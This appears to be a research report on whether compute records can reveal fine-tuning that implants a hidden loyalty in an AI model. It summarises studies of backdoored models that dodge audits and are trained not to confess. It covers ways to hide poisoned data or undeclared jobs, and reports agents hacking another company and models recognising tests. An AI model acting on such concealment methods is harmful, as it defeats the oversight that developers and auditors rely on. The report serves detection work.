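# Can compute accounting detect the fine-tuning that implants a hidden loyalty in an AI model?

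## What a hidden loyalty is and why auditors look at compute records

An AI model has a hidden loyalty if someone has trained it, without disclosing this, to advance the interests of one particular actor. That actor, called the principal, might be a government, a company, a politician or an executive at the firm that built the model. The model works normally for nearly everyone but biases its answers or actions when the principal stands to gain. Most proposals for catching such a model involve testing it. Training also leaves evidence outside the model, because it occupies expensive chips and uses electricity, and developers keep records of both. Compute accounting compares those records with the training that the developer has declared, where "compute" means computing work and the machines that do it.

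*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues, 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests while operators, auditors and users remain unaware. The definition excludes overt loyalties. If a company's published specification directs its assistant to favour the company's products, customers and regulators can read that and object. The definition also excludes emergent misalignment, meaning harmful tendencies that arise in training without anyone intending them, because those tendencies serve no particular actor.

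One real borderline case is Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025 people discovered that it looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI described the behaviour as unintended. If so, nobody implanted a loyalty, but users would have seen the same answers if someone had.

Kwon and colleagues classify loyalties by activation breadth and action-space breadth. Activation breadth ranges from a single password to every conversation the model has, and action-space breadth ranges from one fixed output to whatever the model judges most useful to the principal. A model that inserts one specific security hole when it receives a password is narrow in both respects, and engineers would call this a backdoor. If the password instead makes the model serve the principal generally, activation is still narrow but the action space is broad. A model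 that is broad in both respects looks for a chance to help the principal in every conversation and chooses how to do it.

A narrow loyalty acts only under specific conditions and in a way its maker fixed beforehand. Lamerton and Roger built one in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), which urges users towards extreme acts that would favour a certain politician. With a broad loyalty, Joe Kwon explains in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* (2026), the attacker specifies a goal and leaves the behaviour open, so the model has to represent who the principal is, work out what would help and judge the risk of getting caught. He expects this to take more poisoned training data than a simple backdoor, for which 250 documents can be enough. If he is right, the more dangerous loyalties also need larger training jobs.

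### Who could implant one, and into which model

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, think states are the most likely attackers. States have money, unpublished software flaws to exploit and the means to recruit staff inside a developer. Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders as moderately likely attackers and worry in particular about executives, who can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as normal business and pressure internal reviewers. Junior engineers lack that authority but work directly on the training pipeline and the model files. Terrorist groups might also try, but they could probably do no more than crudely poison public data.

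The remaining suspect is an AI agent whose own goals have gone wrong and which tampers with the training of its successor. Banerjee and Aarne doubted that models at the time could do this. Since then, AI agents have at least gained the access they would need. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's AI research and development led by its model Claude rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. They also report that human staff at frontier companies review less than 0.01% of what internal agents do.

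How much any of these attackers could achieve depends on the developer's security. Tom Davidson distinguishes three levels of security in Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026). Under Plan C, a company audits the trained model by testing its behaviour and examining its internals, but cannot reliably ensure that customers get the model it audited. Plan B also prevents anyone from swapping a widely deployed model for one with different weights or a different prompt. Plan A adds a tamper-proof record of all training data.

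In January 2026, Davidson suspected that frontier companies were at Plan C. If so, an attacker's easiest path is to fine-tune a copy of the model until it is loyal, skip the audit and deploy the copy, with no need for subtle poisoning. He thinks such attacks could become catastrophic once AI matches human experts at AI research, because a loyal model could then pass its loyalty to every model it helps build.

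### Training, and the units that measure it

A language model consists largely of numbers, called weights or parameters, that turn input text into a prediction of what comes next. In pre-training, the developer starts with random weights, runs an enormous amount of text through the model, and adjusts the weights after each batch to improve the predictions. For a frontier model, this takes many thousands of chips running for weeks or months. Fine-tuning continues training the pre-trained model on a comparatively small set of examples, for instance to make it polite, better at code, or loyal to someone.

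LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute. It freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. For a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or nearly 17 million numbers, LoRA at rank 16 (the setting Lamerton and Roger used) adds one matrix of 4,096 by 16 and another of 16 by 4,096. Together they hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many as the block. The product of the two matrices has the same shape as the block, so anyone holding the files can add it to the block after training. The merged model has the same size and layout as the original.

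A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at one moment. Developers save many, and anyone with read access to one can start a fine-tune from it.

Auditors can count what all this consumes in three units:

- A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. Adding up a supermarket receipt with twenty prices takes nineteen. A modern AI chip, or GPU, can do 10^15 or more in a second.
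- A GPU-hour is one such chip occupied for one hour, whatever it computes, much as a hotel charges for the night whether or not the guest sleeps. Ten chips held from six on Friday evening until three on Sunday afternoon make 450 GPU-hours. A cluster of 100,000 chips over 90 days makes 216 million.
- Energy comes in kilowatt-hours. A one-kilowatt microwave oven running for an hour uses one. A busy data-centre GPU, with its share of the server and the cooling, draws very roughly 1 to 1.5 kilowatts, so the ten-chip weekend would use about as much electricity as an average American home does in two or three weeks.

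There is no fixed rate for converting one unit into another. A chip waiting for data still uses GPU-hours, but it does hardly any arithmetic and draws less power than a busy one.

### From the model's behaviour to the developer's records

The obvious way to look for a hidden loyalty is to question the model. In January 2026, Davidson guessed that auditors could probably catch a loyalty in the models of the day just by talking to them. Four months later, Lamerton and Roger ran fixed sets of test prompts on their loyal models and found nothing until the tester knew whom the models were loyal to. Those models were small and their loyalty was deliberately narrow, so the result does not settle whether questioning would work on frontier systems.

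Evidence from frontier developers suggests that audits can miss misalignment. Pistillo and colleagues note that standard alignment evaluations recently failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers had deliberately misaligned, and that models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them. In a 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents that its own models had caused, Anthropic wrote that its auditing before release had given no warning of misalignment so severe. Nobody had designed that misalignment to stay hidden, whereas an attacker can design a loyalty to stay hidden and test it against audits in advance.

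Kwon points out that behavioural testing has one advantage here, which is that the list of plausible principals is finite. An auditor can test whether a model favours a particular government or chief executive, whereas nobody can list every possible trigger phrase. But each candidate needs its own set of tests across many situations, and under Plan C the tests may be run on the wrong model.

Access to material from inside the developer helps auditors a great deal. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) describe an earlier auditing game in which a team with the model's weights and training data uncovered a hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. Outside investigators rarely get that much access. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers conducted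 the only external inquiry, spending six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact their report.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving auditors far more access, including to training processes and the allocation of compute. It describes four levels of assurance. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company itself only at the top level, which is what one would want if the suspect were an executive. According to the paper, the top two levels are not yet feasible, either technically or organisationally.

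The compute records that such an auditor might ask for are mostly mundane, and a developer has reasons to keep them that have nothing to do with loyalties:

- The scheduler is the program that assigns chips to waiting jobs. Its log typically has a line for each job, with the account that submitted it, the start and end times, the number of GPUs and whether the job finished or crashed.
- Bills exist wherever a developer rents its chips. The cloud provider issues them, so an insider at the developer cannot simply edit them.
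- Power meters measure electricity at the level of the chip, the rack or the whole building. They carry no names or purposes, but no job can run without drawing power.
- A run register is the developer's own list of training runs, ideally with the starting checkpoint, the dataset, the purpose and the checkpoints that came out.

Auditors look at compute records because a model with a hidden loyalty can behave impeccably under test, but the fine-tuning that implanted the loyalty still used GPU-hours. The scheduler log, bills and meters give the total compute used, and the run register is the developer's explanation of that total. These records are vulnerable because some of the suspects maintain them. An executive may be able to order a log changed, and AI agents that write a cluster's software may be able to change it without being told to.

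The records may also be incomplete. In the May 2026 version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic set a goal of having comprehensive, central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027, partly to check that insiders, attackers or AI models had not manipulated its training. Anthropic presumably did not have those records in May.

### The question, and what falls outside it

Compute accounting adds up everything a developer's chips did over some period, in GPU-hours or kilowatt-hours, and subtracts every run the developer has declared. The question is whether a small undeclared fine-tune would show in what remains. With the numbers above, that means detecting a weekend's run on ten chips in the accounts of 100,000 chips over three months.

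Compute accounting misses several ways of implanting a loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne consider poisoned training data the main line of attack, and someone can slip poisoned examples into a declared run without using any extra GPU-hours, because the run would have occupied those chips anyway. A state that steals the weights can fine-tune them on its own machines, where the work doesn't appear in the developer's compute records, and then try to smuggle the altered copy back. A loyalty written into a hidden prompt needs no training. A dishonest developer can also declare the job under a false description, so that auditors subtract its compute along with that of the other declared jobs. Compute accounting is most useful against an insider, an executive or an agent who runs a separate fine-tune on the developer's own chips and leaves it out of the register. That is only part of the threat, but it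 includes the swap that Davidson thought easiest under Plan C, provided the attacker does the work in-house.

Finding such a job also doesn't reveal what it taught the model. A block of GPU-hours that matches no declared run is evidence that somebody used the chips, but a researcher's side project or an honest run that someone forgot to register would leave the same gap. To learn what the job taught, an auditor needs its training data, the weights it produced, or the deployed model together with a good guess at the principal. An unexplained block can narrow that search because it comes with a date and perhaps a set of machines and an account. An investigator can then ask which checkpoint those machines read and which files they wrote. The auditor would still have to show that the resulting weights reached customers, because a model with a hidden loyalty doesn't help its principal unless someone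 deploys it.

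## How much compute it takes to implant a loyalty

No one has reported how much compute it takes to implant a loyalty in a frontier model. But researchers have implanted loyalties and other hidden behaviours in smaller models and reported how much training data they used. The amount of data and the size of the model largely determine the number of FLOP, which can be converted to GPU-hours by assuming a chip speed.

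### Lamerton and Roger's loyal models

Lamerton and Roger used LoRA to fine-tune three versions of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an openly available language model from Alibaba, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. They trained each version on the same 60,237 synthetic conversations, going through the set about 1.35 times, for a total of roughly 81,000 conversations per model, counting repeats.

The models were tested on new conversations written by a different AI model. When a user held extreme views and acting on them would have helped the chosen politician, the models encouraged extreme action in 70.0%, 69.5% and 70.0% of conversations, from smallest to largest. They did so at most once in 40 conversations when the user wasn't extreme, and at most once in 100 when a different politician stood to gain. The largest model is about twenty times the size of the smallest and reached the same rate on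 the same data.

The loyalties were hard to find. Lamerton and Roger simulated auditors with five levels of knowledge, from someone who knows only that models can have hidden objectives to someone who knows everything about this one. At each level they ran five kinds of fixed test, with 30 answers per kind. Without the politician's name, even auditors who knew what triggered the loyalty found nothing. Knowing the name raised the overall detection rate to between 3% and 6% in the three models. The highest single result was 17%, from asking the 7-billion-parameter model directly.

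The study also tested Petri, an automated agent that holds long conversations with a model and looks for bad behaviour. Petri's scores separated the loyal models from the untouched originals only when it was told both the politician and the activating conditions, and even then the separation was messy. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, apparently goes along with many prompts. Its untouched version gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of those audits, compared with 40% for the loyal version.

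A simpler behaviour took far less data. Lamerton and Roger trained the 7-billion-parameter model, with the same LoRA settings, to answer one fixed sentence with another. It did so every time after 896 training samples, but at about that point it also gave the fixed answer in 21% of conversations where it shouldn't have. That rate didn't fall to 1% until 16,000 samples.

### From conversations to FLOP

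Language models process text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word. A standard estimate of training compute is

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 comes from three steps, each of which uses every weight once per token:

- In the forward pass, the chip multiplies an incoming number by the weight and adds the product to a running sum. That is two operations.
- In the backward pass, the chip starts from the error in the model's prediction and works back through the layers, to find how much each one contributed. This again takes a multiplication and an addition per weight.
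- The chip then computes a correction for the weight itself, by multiplying the number that came in by the error that came back, and adds it to the corrections from other tokens. That makes six.

The formula leaves out some arithmetic that doesn't involve weights, mainly the model's comparisons between tokens, but these add little compute in conversations of ordinary length.

LoRA reduces the compute for fine-tuning by a little under a third, and it reduces memory use by more. It trains under 1% as many numbers as full fine-tuning, but the text still has to pass forward through all the frozen weights, and the error still has to pass back through them to reach the small trained matrices in earlier layers. LoRA only skips calculating corrections to the frozen weights, which lowers the compute from 6 operations per weight per token to a little over 4.

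To save memory, Lamerton and Roger also used a common technique in which the chip discards most of the forward pass's intermediate results and recomputes them during the backward pass. This adds another two operations per weight, so LoRA with recomputation again takes about 6, and full fine-tuning with recomputation takes 8. Whether the repeated operations should count as useful work is one of the questions in measuring utilisation. During training, Lamerton and Roger also ran some ordinary conversations through both the original and the new model to keep the new model's everyday answers from drifting. That probably added about a fifth to the compute, and the estimates below leave it out.

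### The example job

If each conversation is 1,000 tokens long, fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter model on 81,000 conversations takes 6 × 32 billion × 81 million, or about 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP.

Chips rarely reach their peak speed, because they spend part of the time waiting for data or for one another. If a chip with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second sustains 3 × 10^14, the job takes about 15 hours. The 7-billion-parameter model would take about three hours and the 1.5-billion-parameter model about 40 minutes. An individual could afford any of these runs.

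A frontier model is much larger, though developers seldom publish the size. Many big models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only part of their weights, and the formula should count only that part, called the active parameters. With 10^12 active parameters, each conversation takes 6 × 10^15 FLOP, or 20 seconds on one chip. All 81,000 take about 4.9 × 10^20 FLOP, or some 450 GPU-hours. This is the job from the previous section that takes ten chips a weekend, and the rest of the report uses it as the example.

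A large pre-training run might use 10^26 FLOP. The example job uses about five millionths of that.

None of the inputs is certain, so it's worth seeing how far each one moves the result when the others stay as they are:

| Assumption | Example job | Alternative | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per conversation | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,350 |
| Active parameters | 10^12 | 2 × 10^11 | 90 |
| | | 3 × 10^12 | 1,350 |
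| FLOP per parameter per token | 6 | 4 (LoRA, no recomputation) | 300 |
| | | 8 (full fine-tuning, recomputation) | 600 |
| FLOP per second per chip | 3 × 10^14 | 10^14 | 1,350 |
| | | 10^15 | 135 |
| Conversations seen | 81,000 | 8,100 | 45 |
| | | 810,000 | 4,500 |

The 1,000-token figure is probably low. Lamerton and Roger don't report how long their conversations were, but an AI judge scored every answer in their test conversations and made 34,447 judgements on 3,500 of them, or about ten per conversation. Ten answers and their prompts could easily total 2,000 or 3,000 tokens. The training conversations may have been shorter than the test ones, since different models wrote them.

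The assumed chip speed could be too high or too low. A hurried attacker with badly configured software might get a third of it, while the newest chips have peak speeds much higher than 10^15 operations per second.

If the number of conversations stays fixed and every other quantity in the table has its lowest-compute value, the fine-tuning takes about 18 GPU-hours. With the highest-compute values, it takes about 16,000. The example job falls within this range, and I would be surprised if implanting a narrow loyalty in a frontier model fell outside it.

 

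The most questionable assumption is that a trillion-parameter model needs no more conversations than a 32-billion-parameter one. Lamerton and Roger's results at three model sizes support it, but a trillion parameters is about thirty times the size of their largest model. A study they cite, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), by Souly, Rando and colleagues, adds some further support. The figure of 250 documents for a simple backdoor comes from this study, and it held at every model size tested, up to 13 billion parameters. If loyalties behave like backdoors in this respect, compute grows only in proportion to model size.

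### Other hidden behaviours

Two other experiments used quite different amounts of data. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of 56 models for testing auditors, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One is a secret loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. The main models started from Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available Meta model with 70 billion parameters.

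LoRA fine-tuning implanted each behaviour in a single pass through the data. Some models trained on 6,000 conversations, half of them demonstrations of the behaviour and half ordinary. The others trained on 40,000 documents that described the behaviour. All the models then showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did.

Many of the models also admitted to the behaviour when asked, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained them further not to confess. This made auditing much harder. An AI investigator allowed ten guesses per attempt identified the behaviour in 51% of attempts on the easiest group of models, which had been trained on documents and then given the weaker form of anti-confession training. It succeeded in 22% of attempts on the hardest group, which had been trained on demonstrations and then given the stronger form.

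Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, worked with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. This is the auditing game that Goyal, Cen and Ho describe. The hidden objective was to please reward models, which are the automated graders that score a model's answers in some kinds of training. The training had three stages:

- The model read 522,670 synthetic documents about 52 invented quirks of reward models, such as a fondness for recipes that contain chocolate.
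- It then trained on 74,177 sample conversations, a little over half of which exploited at least one quirk.
- Finally it went through 100 steps of reinforcement learning, in which a program rewarded it for exploiting the quirks and penalised it for mentioning them.

Marks and colleagues kept five of the quirks out of the two later stages, but the model's rate of exploiting them still rose from 20% after training on the documents to 45% at the end. It had therefore learned something more general than a list of habits. On prompts designed to expose its objective, the model revealed it in about 40% of answers before the reinforcement learning and about 3% afterwards. The auditing teams that could search the training data still found the objective, and the fastest found the incriminating documents in 90 minutes.

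Anthropic hasn't published the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so nobody outside can work out the compute for that job directly. But all of these experiments can be put on one scale by asking what the same number of samples would cost on the example model, at 1,000 tokens each:

| Behaviour | Samples seen | GPU-hours at 10^12 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger and answer (Lamerton and Roger) | 896 | 5 |
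| Preference for Russia, from demonstrations (Sheshadri and colleagues) | 6,000 | 33 |
| Preference for Russia, from documents (Sheshadri and colleagues) | 40,000 | 220 |
| Narrow loyalty to a politician (Lamerton and Roger) | 81,000 | 450 |
| Hidden objective (Marks and colleagues) | 597,000 | 3,300 |

The rows for the Russian preference leave out the training against confession. The last row leaves out the reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and the compute depends on how many it writes per step. At its lower end, the table therefore understates the compute an attacker needs, since a model that confesses as soon as anyone asks does not keep its loyalty hidden.

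### Does a broad loyalty need much more?

All of this concerns fairly narrow, or at least mild, behaviours. Broad loyalties may be different, but people dispute Kwon's view that they need much more training data.

A commenter on his article strongly disagreed, arguing that a frontier model can already describe the Chinese Communist Party, roughly what it wants and how a person secretly loyal to it would behave. A prompt of a few lines could produce the behaviour without training. On this view, training only has to link this behaviour to some signal, which should take little data.

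Kwon accepted that the model can represent the principal mostly from its existing knowledge, but he still thinks it is hard to get the model to pursue the principal's interests. A model might learn to give partisan advice to users who ask for it, but do nothing unusual when it writes software for the principal's military rival. He agrees that how much extra data it would take to fix this is an open empirical question.

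Some evidence supports Kwon. Lamerton and Roger used 81,000 samples to implant their loyalty, about 90 times the 896 they used for a fixed trigger, and they attribute the difference to the complexity of the behaviour. That comparison somewhat overstates his case, because the trigger was still misfiring badly after 896 samples. Making the trigger discreet took 16,000 samples, and the loyalty needed only about five times as many. Better evidence for Kwon is that the loyalty generalised poorly even after 81,000 samples. It activated in 70% of the written test conversations but in only 40% to 50% of Petri's, where the agent knew exactly what to look for. Lamerton and Roger think a well-resourced attacker with better data could close this gap.

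The strongest evidence for the commenter's side is probably the 3,000 demonstrations that gave a 70-billion-parameter model a lean towards Russia. Models also sometimes generalise far beyond their training. Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026) quotes a description of an experiment in which researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the good Terminator from the second film. When they told it that the year was 1984, it adopted the murderous goals of the Terminator from the first film. The model evidently knew the films already, so the training only had to draw on that knowledge.

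Marks and colleagues used nearly 600,000 samples to train a model to pursue one general objective, but almost 90% of them were documents that taught it facts about a fictional world. An attacker whose principal is a real government or a famous executive can skip that stage. Training the example model on the remaining 74,177 samples would take about 410 GPU-hours, close to the compute used by the example job. The experiment therefore supports Kwon less than its total sample count suggests.

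Nobody has yet shown a fully broad loyalty, and *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* calls it an open question whether current methods can produce one. *Constitutional AI Widens Narrow Secret Loyalty of LLMs* reports a small step in that direction. Further training gave one of Lamerton and Roger's smallest models a wider range of disloyal actions without making it less selective about when to act.

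The data requirement for a broad loyalty is therefore uncertain by a factor of perhaps a hundred. A job a hundred times the size of the example would take 45,000 GPU-hours, which is just under two days on 1,000 chips, or 0.02% of what a cluster of 100,000 chips has available in 90 days. Even if Kwon is right by a wide margin, the job is still small next to everything else a frontier developer runs.

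### Dilution

An attacker may want to hide poisoned conversations among ordinary ones, and if the fine-tuning is a separate job, the ordinary ones take compute too. Lamerton and Roger trained three more versions of the 7-billion model, with poisoned conversations making up 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125% of the data, respectively. They showed each model about 48,000 poisoned conversations and varied the amount of harmless data.

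Diluting to 12.5% takes about 384,000 conversations in total, and diluting to 3.125% takes about 1.5 million, 19 times as many as in the original run. On the example model, the three jobs would take roughly 2,100, 4,300 and 8,500 GPU-hours. The loyalty survived dilution fairly well, with activation rates of 61.5%, 64.5% and 55.5%. But in Petri's audits the diluted models hardly ever activated, even when the agent knew everything. This could help an attacker by making the model harder to catch, or hurt the attacker if the model also fails to act for real users.

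Dilution makes the data harder to check. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, rate 100 random conversations from each mix for how concerning they were as training data. Of the conversations that got the worst rating, five of seven were poisoned in the 12.5% mix, three of five in the 6.25% mix and one of three in the 3.125% mix. In these small samples, someone who read only the worst-rated conversations would have found a poisoned one in each mix. Lamerton and Roger think that one is enough to start an investigation, but they warn that attackers can craft subtler data that gets past such a monitor.

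If an attacker runs a separate job, mixing in harmless data makes the loyalty data harder for a reader to spot but makes the job bigger in the compute records. If the job is undeclared, nobody will read its data unless they find the job first, so the attacker has little reason to dilute it. Dilution makes more sense inside a declared run, where the harmless data is already there and the developer is paying for it.

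That case sets the lower limit on the added compute, which is zero if the poisoned text replaces other text and barely more if it is added to the training data. A run of 10^26 FLOP on a model with 10^12 active parameters processes about 1.7 × 10^13 tokens, so Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, at 1,000 tokens each, would enlarge the run by about 15 parts in a billion.

A loyalty is much more complex than a simple backdoor, and based on Lamerton and Roger's evidence, it might need tens of thousands of poisoned conversations. That many would be easier to find, but they would add no compute if they replaced other conversations in a declared fine-tune. Some useful attacks still need very little data. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites a 2026 result by Bowers and colleagues, in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to put a backdoor in a classifier, a separate model that screens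 for harmful content. An attacker who controls the classifier monitoring a loyal model doesn't have to hide the loyalty quite as well.

### The rest of the project

The final fine-tune produces the loyal weights, but an attacker also has to write the training data, try out different versions and check whether the result survives an audit.

**Data.** Writing a token takes only a forward pass, or 2 FLOP per parameter, but chips usually generate text much less efficiently than they train. A trillion-parameter model writing 60,000 conversations at a fifth of the training speed would take about 560 GPU-hours, which is more than the fine-tune itself. Some of the output will also be unusable. Marks and colleagues threw away about a quarter of the sample conversations they generated.

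**Trials.** Lamerton and Roger's paper covers eight training runs, and they presumably ran others they didn't write up. According to *Why Formation Research Is Working on Secret Loyalties*, the project began with a six-week pilot and took a few more months to produce its first loyal models. Eight runs the size of the example job would take 3,600 GPU-hours.

**Testing against audits.** Sheshadri and colleagues gave their AI investigator 16 attempts at each model with each of 13 sets of tools, and it wrote about 25,000 tokens per attempt. Repeating that on one frontier model would take roughly 100 GPU-hours, if the investigator is as large as the model under test and both write the same amount. Repeating it after each of the eight runs would take about 800 GPU-hours.

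Together these come to about 5,000 GPU-hours, eleven times as much as the example job. This is a rough figure, and the number of trials is mostly a guess. Attackers may be limited more by skill than by chips. *How Much Should We Worry About Secretly Loyal AIs* predicts that the job will be too hard for a lone researcher without a lot of help from AI, and that an attacker will probably hand it to an automated researcher inside the company.

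According to the same article, any training the developer does after the loyalty is implanted may wear it away, so the attacker may need to use compute more than once. The attacker could train the model to resist later changes, which the article regards as necessary for a loyalty implanted early, and nobody knows how much compute that would take. The attacker could instead implant the loyalty at the very end of training. But developers keep updating their models after release, so an attacker who swaps in a loyal copy would have to do it again with each update. With monthly updates, that is twelve example jobs a year, or 5,400 GPU-hours, with no more than about 1,350 in any quarter.

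An attacker could do most of the project without using the developer's chips. Lamerton and Roger generated their training data with DeepSeek 3.1 and Llama 3.3, which anyone can download and run elsewhere. Implanting the loyalty also worked equally well at every model size they tried, so an attacker could run most of the trials on a small open model at a few GPU-hours each. Only the jobs that need the developer's own weights have to run where those weights are, and those jobs could use as little as the final 450 GPU-hours.

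How much of the rest happens on the developer's computers depends on who the attacker is. A state can prepare everything on its own machines and have a recruit submit one job. An insider acting alone may have no other computers to use. Banerjee and Aarne point out that an AI agent tampering with its successor is confined to the environment where the developer runs it. Unless it gets access to outside computers, its whole project would show up in the developer's GPU-hours.

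## How compute accounting compares declared and total use

If an attacker fine-tunes a model on the developer's own chips, the developer's total compute use includes that job, and an auditor has to find it among the chips' other jobs. Researchers working on arms control developed the methods for attempting this. They worried about countries secretly training very large models and mostly set small jobs aside.

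*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a system for checking that developers follow agreed rules on large training runs. Software built into each chip would store a fingerprint of the model weights in the chip's memory at random moments, about once every ten days. The developer would keep a transcript of every run, with its data, settings and intermediate checkpoints. Inspectors would pick chips at random, read the fingerprints and ask for a transcript that explains each one. Governments would also track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody could train on hidden ones.

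Shavit calculated that, for an owner of 100,000 chips, 60 inspections a year give a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10^26 FLOP. Catching a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, takes about 24,300 inspections a year. The example job uses about 640 times less compute than GPT-3's training did. Its ten chips would save about two snapshots in total over a weekend. If the attacker used LoRA, those snapshots would mostly show the frozen weights of a declared model and look like ordinary use of it.

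Shavit's inspectors sample chips and do not add up hours of use. Heim and colleagues (2024), who studied what cloud companies could report to regulators, used "compute accounting" to mean estimating how much compute a customer consumed on a particular cluster. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, use the term for comparing an estimate of the compute that was available with an estimate of what it was used for. Of the two methods, only the comparison can reveal an undeclared job.

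Baker and colleagues adapted their framework from nuclear inspection, where the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that a country's declarations are both correct and complete. For AI, completeness means that nobody has hidden a cluster or used a known cluster for something undeclared. Compute accounting deals with undeclared use of known clusters.

### The balance

The comparison comes down to one subtraction:

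unaccounted compute = total use − verified declared use

Suppose the chips in the example cluster were active for 200 million of their 216 million GPU-hours, and the auditor has verified declared jobs totaling 190 million. That leaves 10 million GPU-hours unaccounted for.

Whether 10 million unexplained GPU-hours is a lot depends on what the auditor is looking for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how a data centre could show compliance with a treaty by explaining enough of its GPU-hours that the remainder could not contain a violation. At the chip speed assumed for the example job, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 93 million GPU-hours, so a remainder of 10 million is too small to contain one. The same remainder could contain 22,000 example jobs.

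Some of the evidence that Scher and Thiergart would accept doesn't help against small jobs. They suggest restricting the data connections between groups of chips, with 128 chips per group as an example. Large training runs need fast links between thousands of chips, so an inspector could rule out a restricted group's involvement in one without knowing what the group computed. A fine-tune on ten chips fits inside one group, so the restriction wouldn't slow it down.

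To subtract declared use from total use, the auditor needs both in the same unit. Chip-hours are easy to count, but declared jobs are described by their models and data, which convert most directly into FLOP. Baker and colleagues consider converting between the two units the core problem, because nobody can read a chip's rate of computation off a meter.

### Model FLOP and hardware FLOP

The FLOP in a training run can be counted in two ways. Model FLOP are the operations the training mathematically requires, each counted once. Hardware FLOP are all the operations the chips execute, including repeats such as the recomputation that Lamerton and Roger used to save memory.

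Dividing each count by the chip's peak capacity gives a measure of utilisation. If a chip with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second executes 6 × 10^14 per second, and a quarter of those are repeats, its hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) is 60% and its model FLOP utilisation (MFU) is 45%.

Suppose a developer honestly declares a run of 10^25 model FLOP, but the chips execute 1.5 × 10^25 because of recomputation. An auditor who infers the total from the chips' power use would find another 5 × 10^24 FLOP with no declared purpose, which could be recomputation or about ten thousand example jobs. Scher and Thiergart warn that a developer could exploit the gap between required and executed operations to do illicit computation.

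The auditor can narrow the gap by calculating the effect of recomputing the whole forward pass once. This raises the count from 6 operations per weight per token to 8, which would bring a run of 10^25 operations to about 1.33 × 10^25. The developer would then have to explain the remaining 1.7 × 10^24, perhaps by showing that its software recomputes some results more than once.

### Option A: chip-hours, assuming efficient use

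Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do the balance. In Option A, the auditor counts the hours for which the chips were active, then works out how many hours the declared jobs should have taken if the developer ran them efficiently:

chip-hours accounted for = declared model FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per hour × MFU)

Suppose a developer declares one run of 10^25 FLOP on chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, or 3.6 × 10^18 per hour. The auditor assumes an MFU of 50%, so the run should have taken 5.6 million chip-hours. The meters recorded 7 million, which leaves 1.4 million unaccounted for. Either somebody used the chips for another job, or the run reached an MFU of only 40%.

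The count of chip-hours is the most trustworthy input. An electricity meter on each server shows when the server was active, and because the industry bills by the chip-hour, the auditor can also check billing records. The auditor also has to trust the chip's stated peak speed. Baker and colleagues worry that a chipmaker might misstate it to help a developer in the same country, and suggest comparing the chip with known ones or physically scanning it. That concern applies to treaty inspections. For a company using widely sold chips, the published figure should be good enough.

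The MFU is the weak point because, as Baker and colleagues note, it runs from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, the hardware and the software. An auditor can estimate it from what similar runs have achieved or from a theoretical model of the chips, but large uncertainty may remain. The auditor also needs a separate estimate for each kind of work, since a value that suits pre-training would be wrong for answering customers' prompts.

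### Option B: operations, inferred from power

In Option B, the auditor measures how much electricity the chips used and converts that into hardware FLOP:

total hardware FLOP = power × FLOP per joule, added up over time

A joule is the energy that one watt delivers in a second. The declared side needs converting too, because the developer has declared model FLOP:

hardware FLOP accounted for = declared model FLOP × (HFU ÷ MFU)

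Suppose the chips used 5 million kilowatt-hours, or 1.8 × 10^13 joules, and the auditor's tests show about 10^12 FLOP per joule for this kind of work. The chips then executed about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer has declared 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and says that its software recomputes every forward pass once, so HFU ÷ MFU is 8 ÷ 6. The declared work then accounts for 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, leaving 2 × 10^24 unaccounted for. If the auditor rejected the recomputation claim and set the ratio to 1, the unaccounted compute would be three times as large.

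Unlike Option A, this option doesn't require the auditor to assume that the developer kept every chip busy, because a chip that is waiting for data draws less power. But FLOP per joule is hard to estimate because it varies with the type of arithmetic, the amount of data moving in and out of memory, the clock speed, the cooling and the chip's age. Baker and colleagues think auditors could model it with small error bars for any given workload, but they would still need to know the workload.

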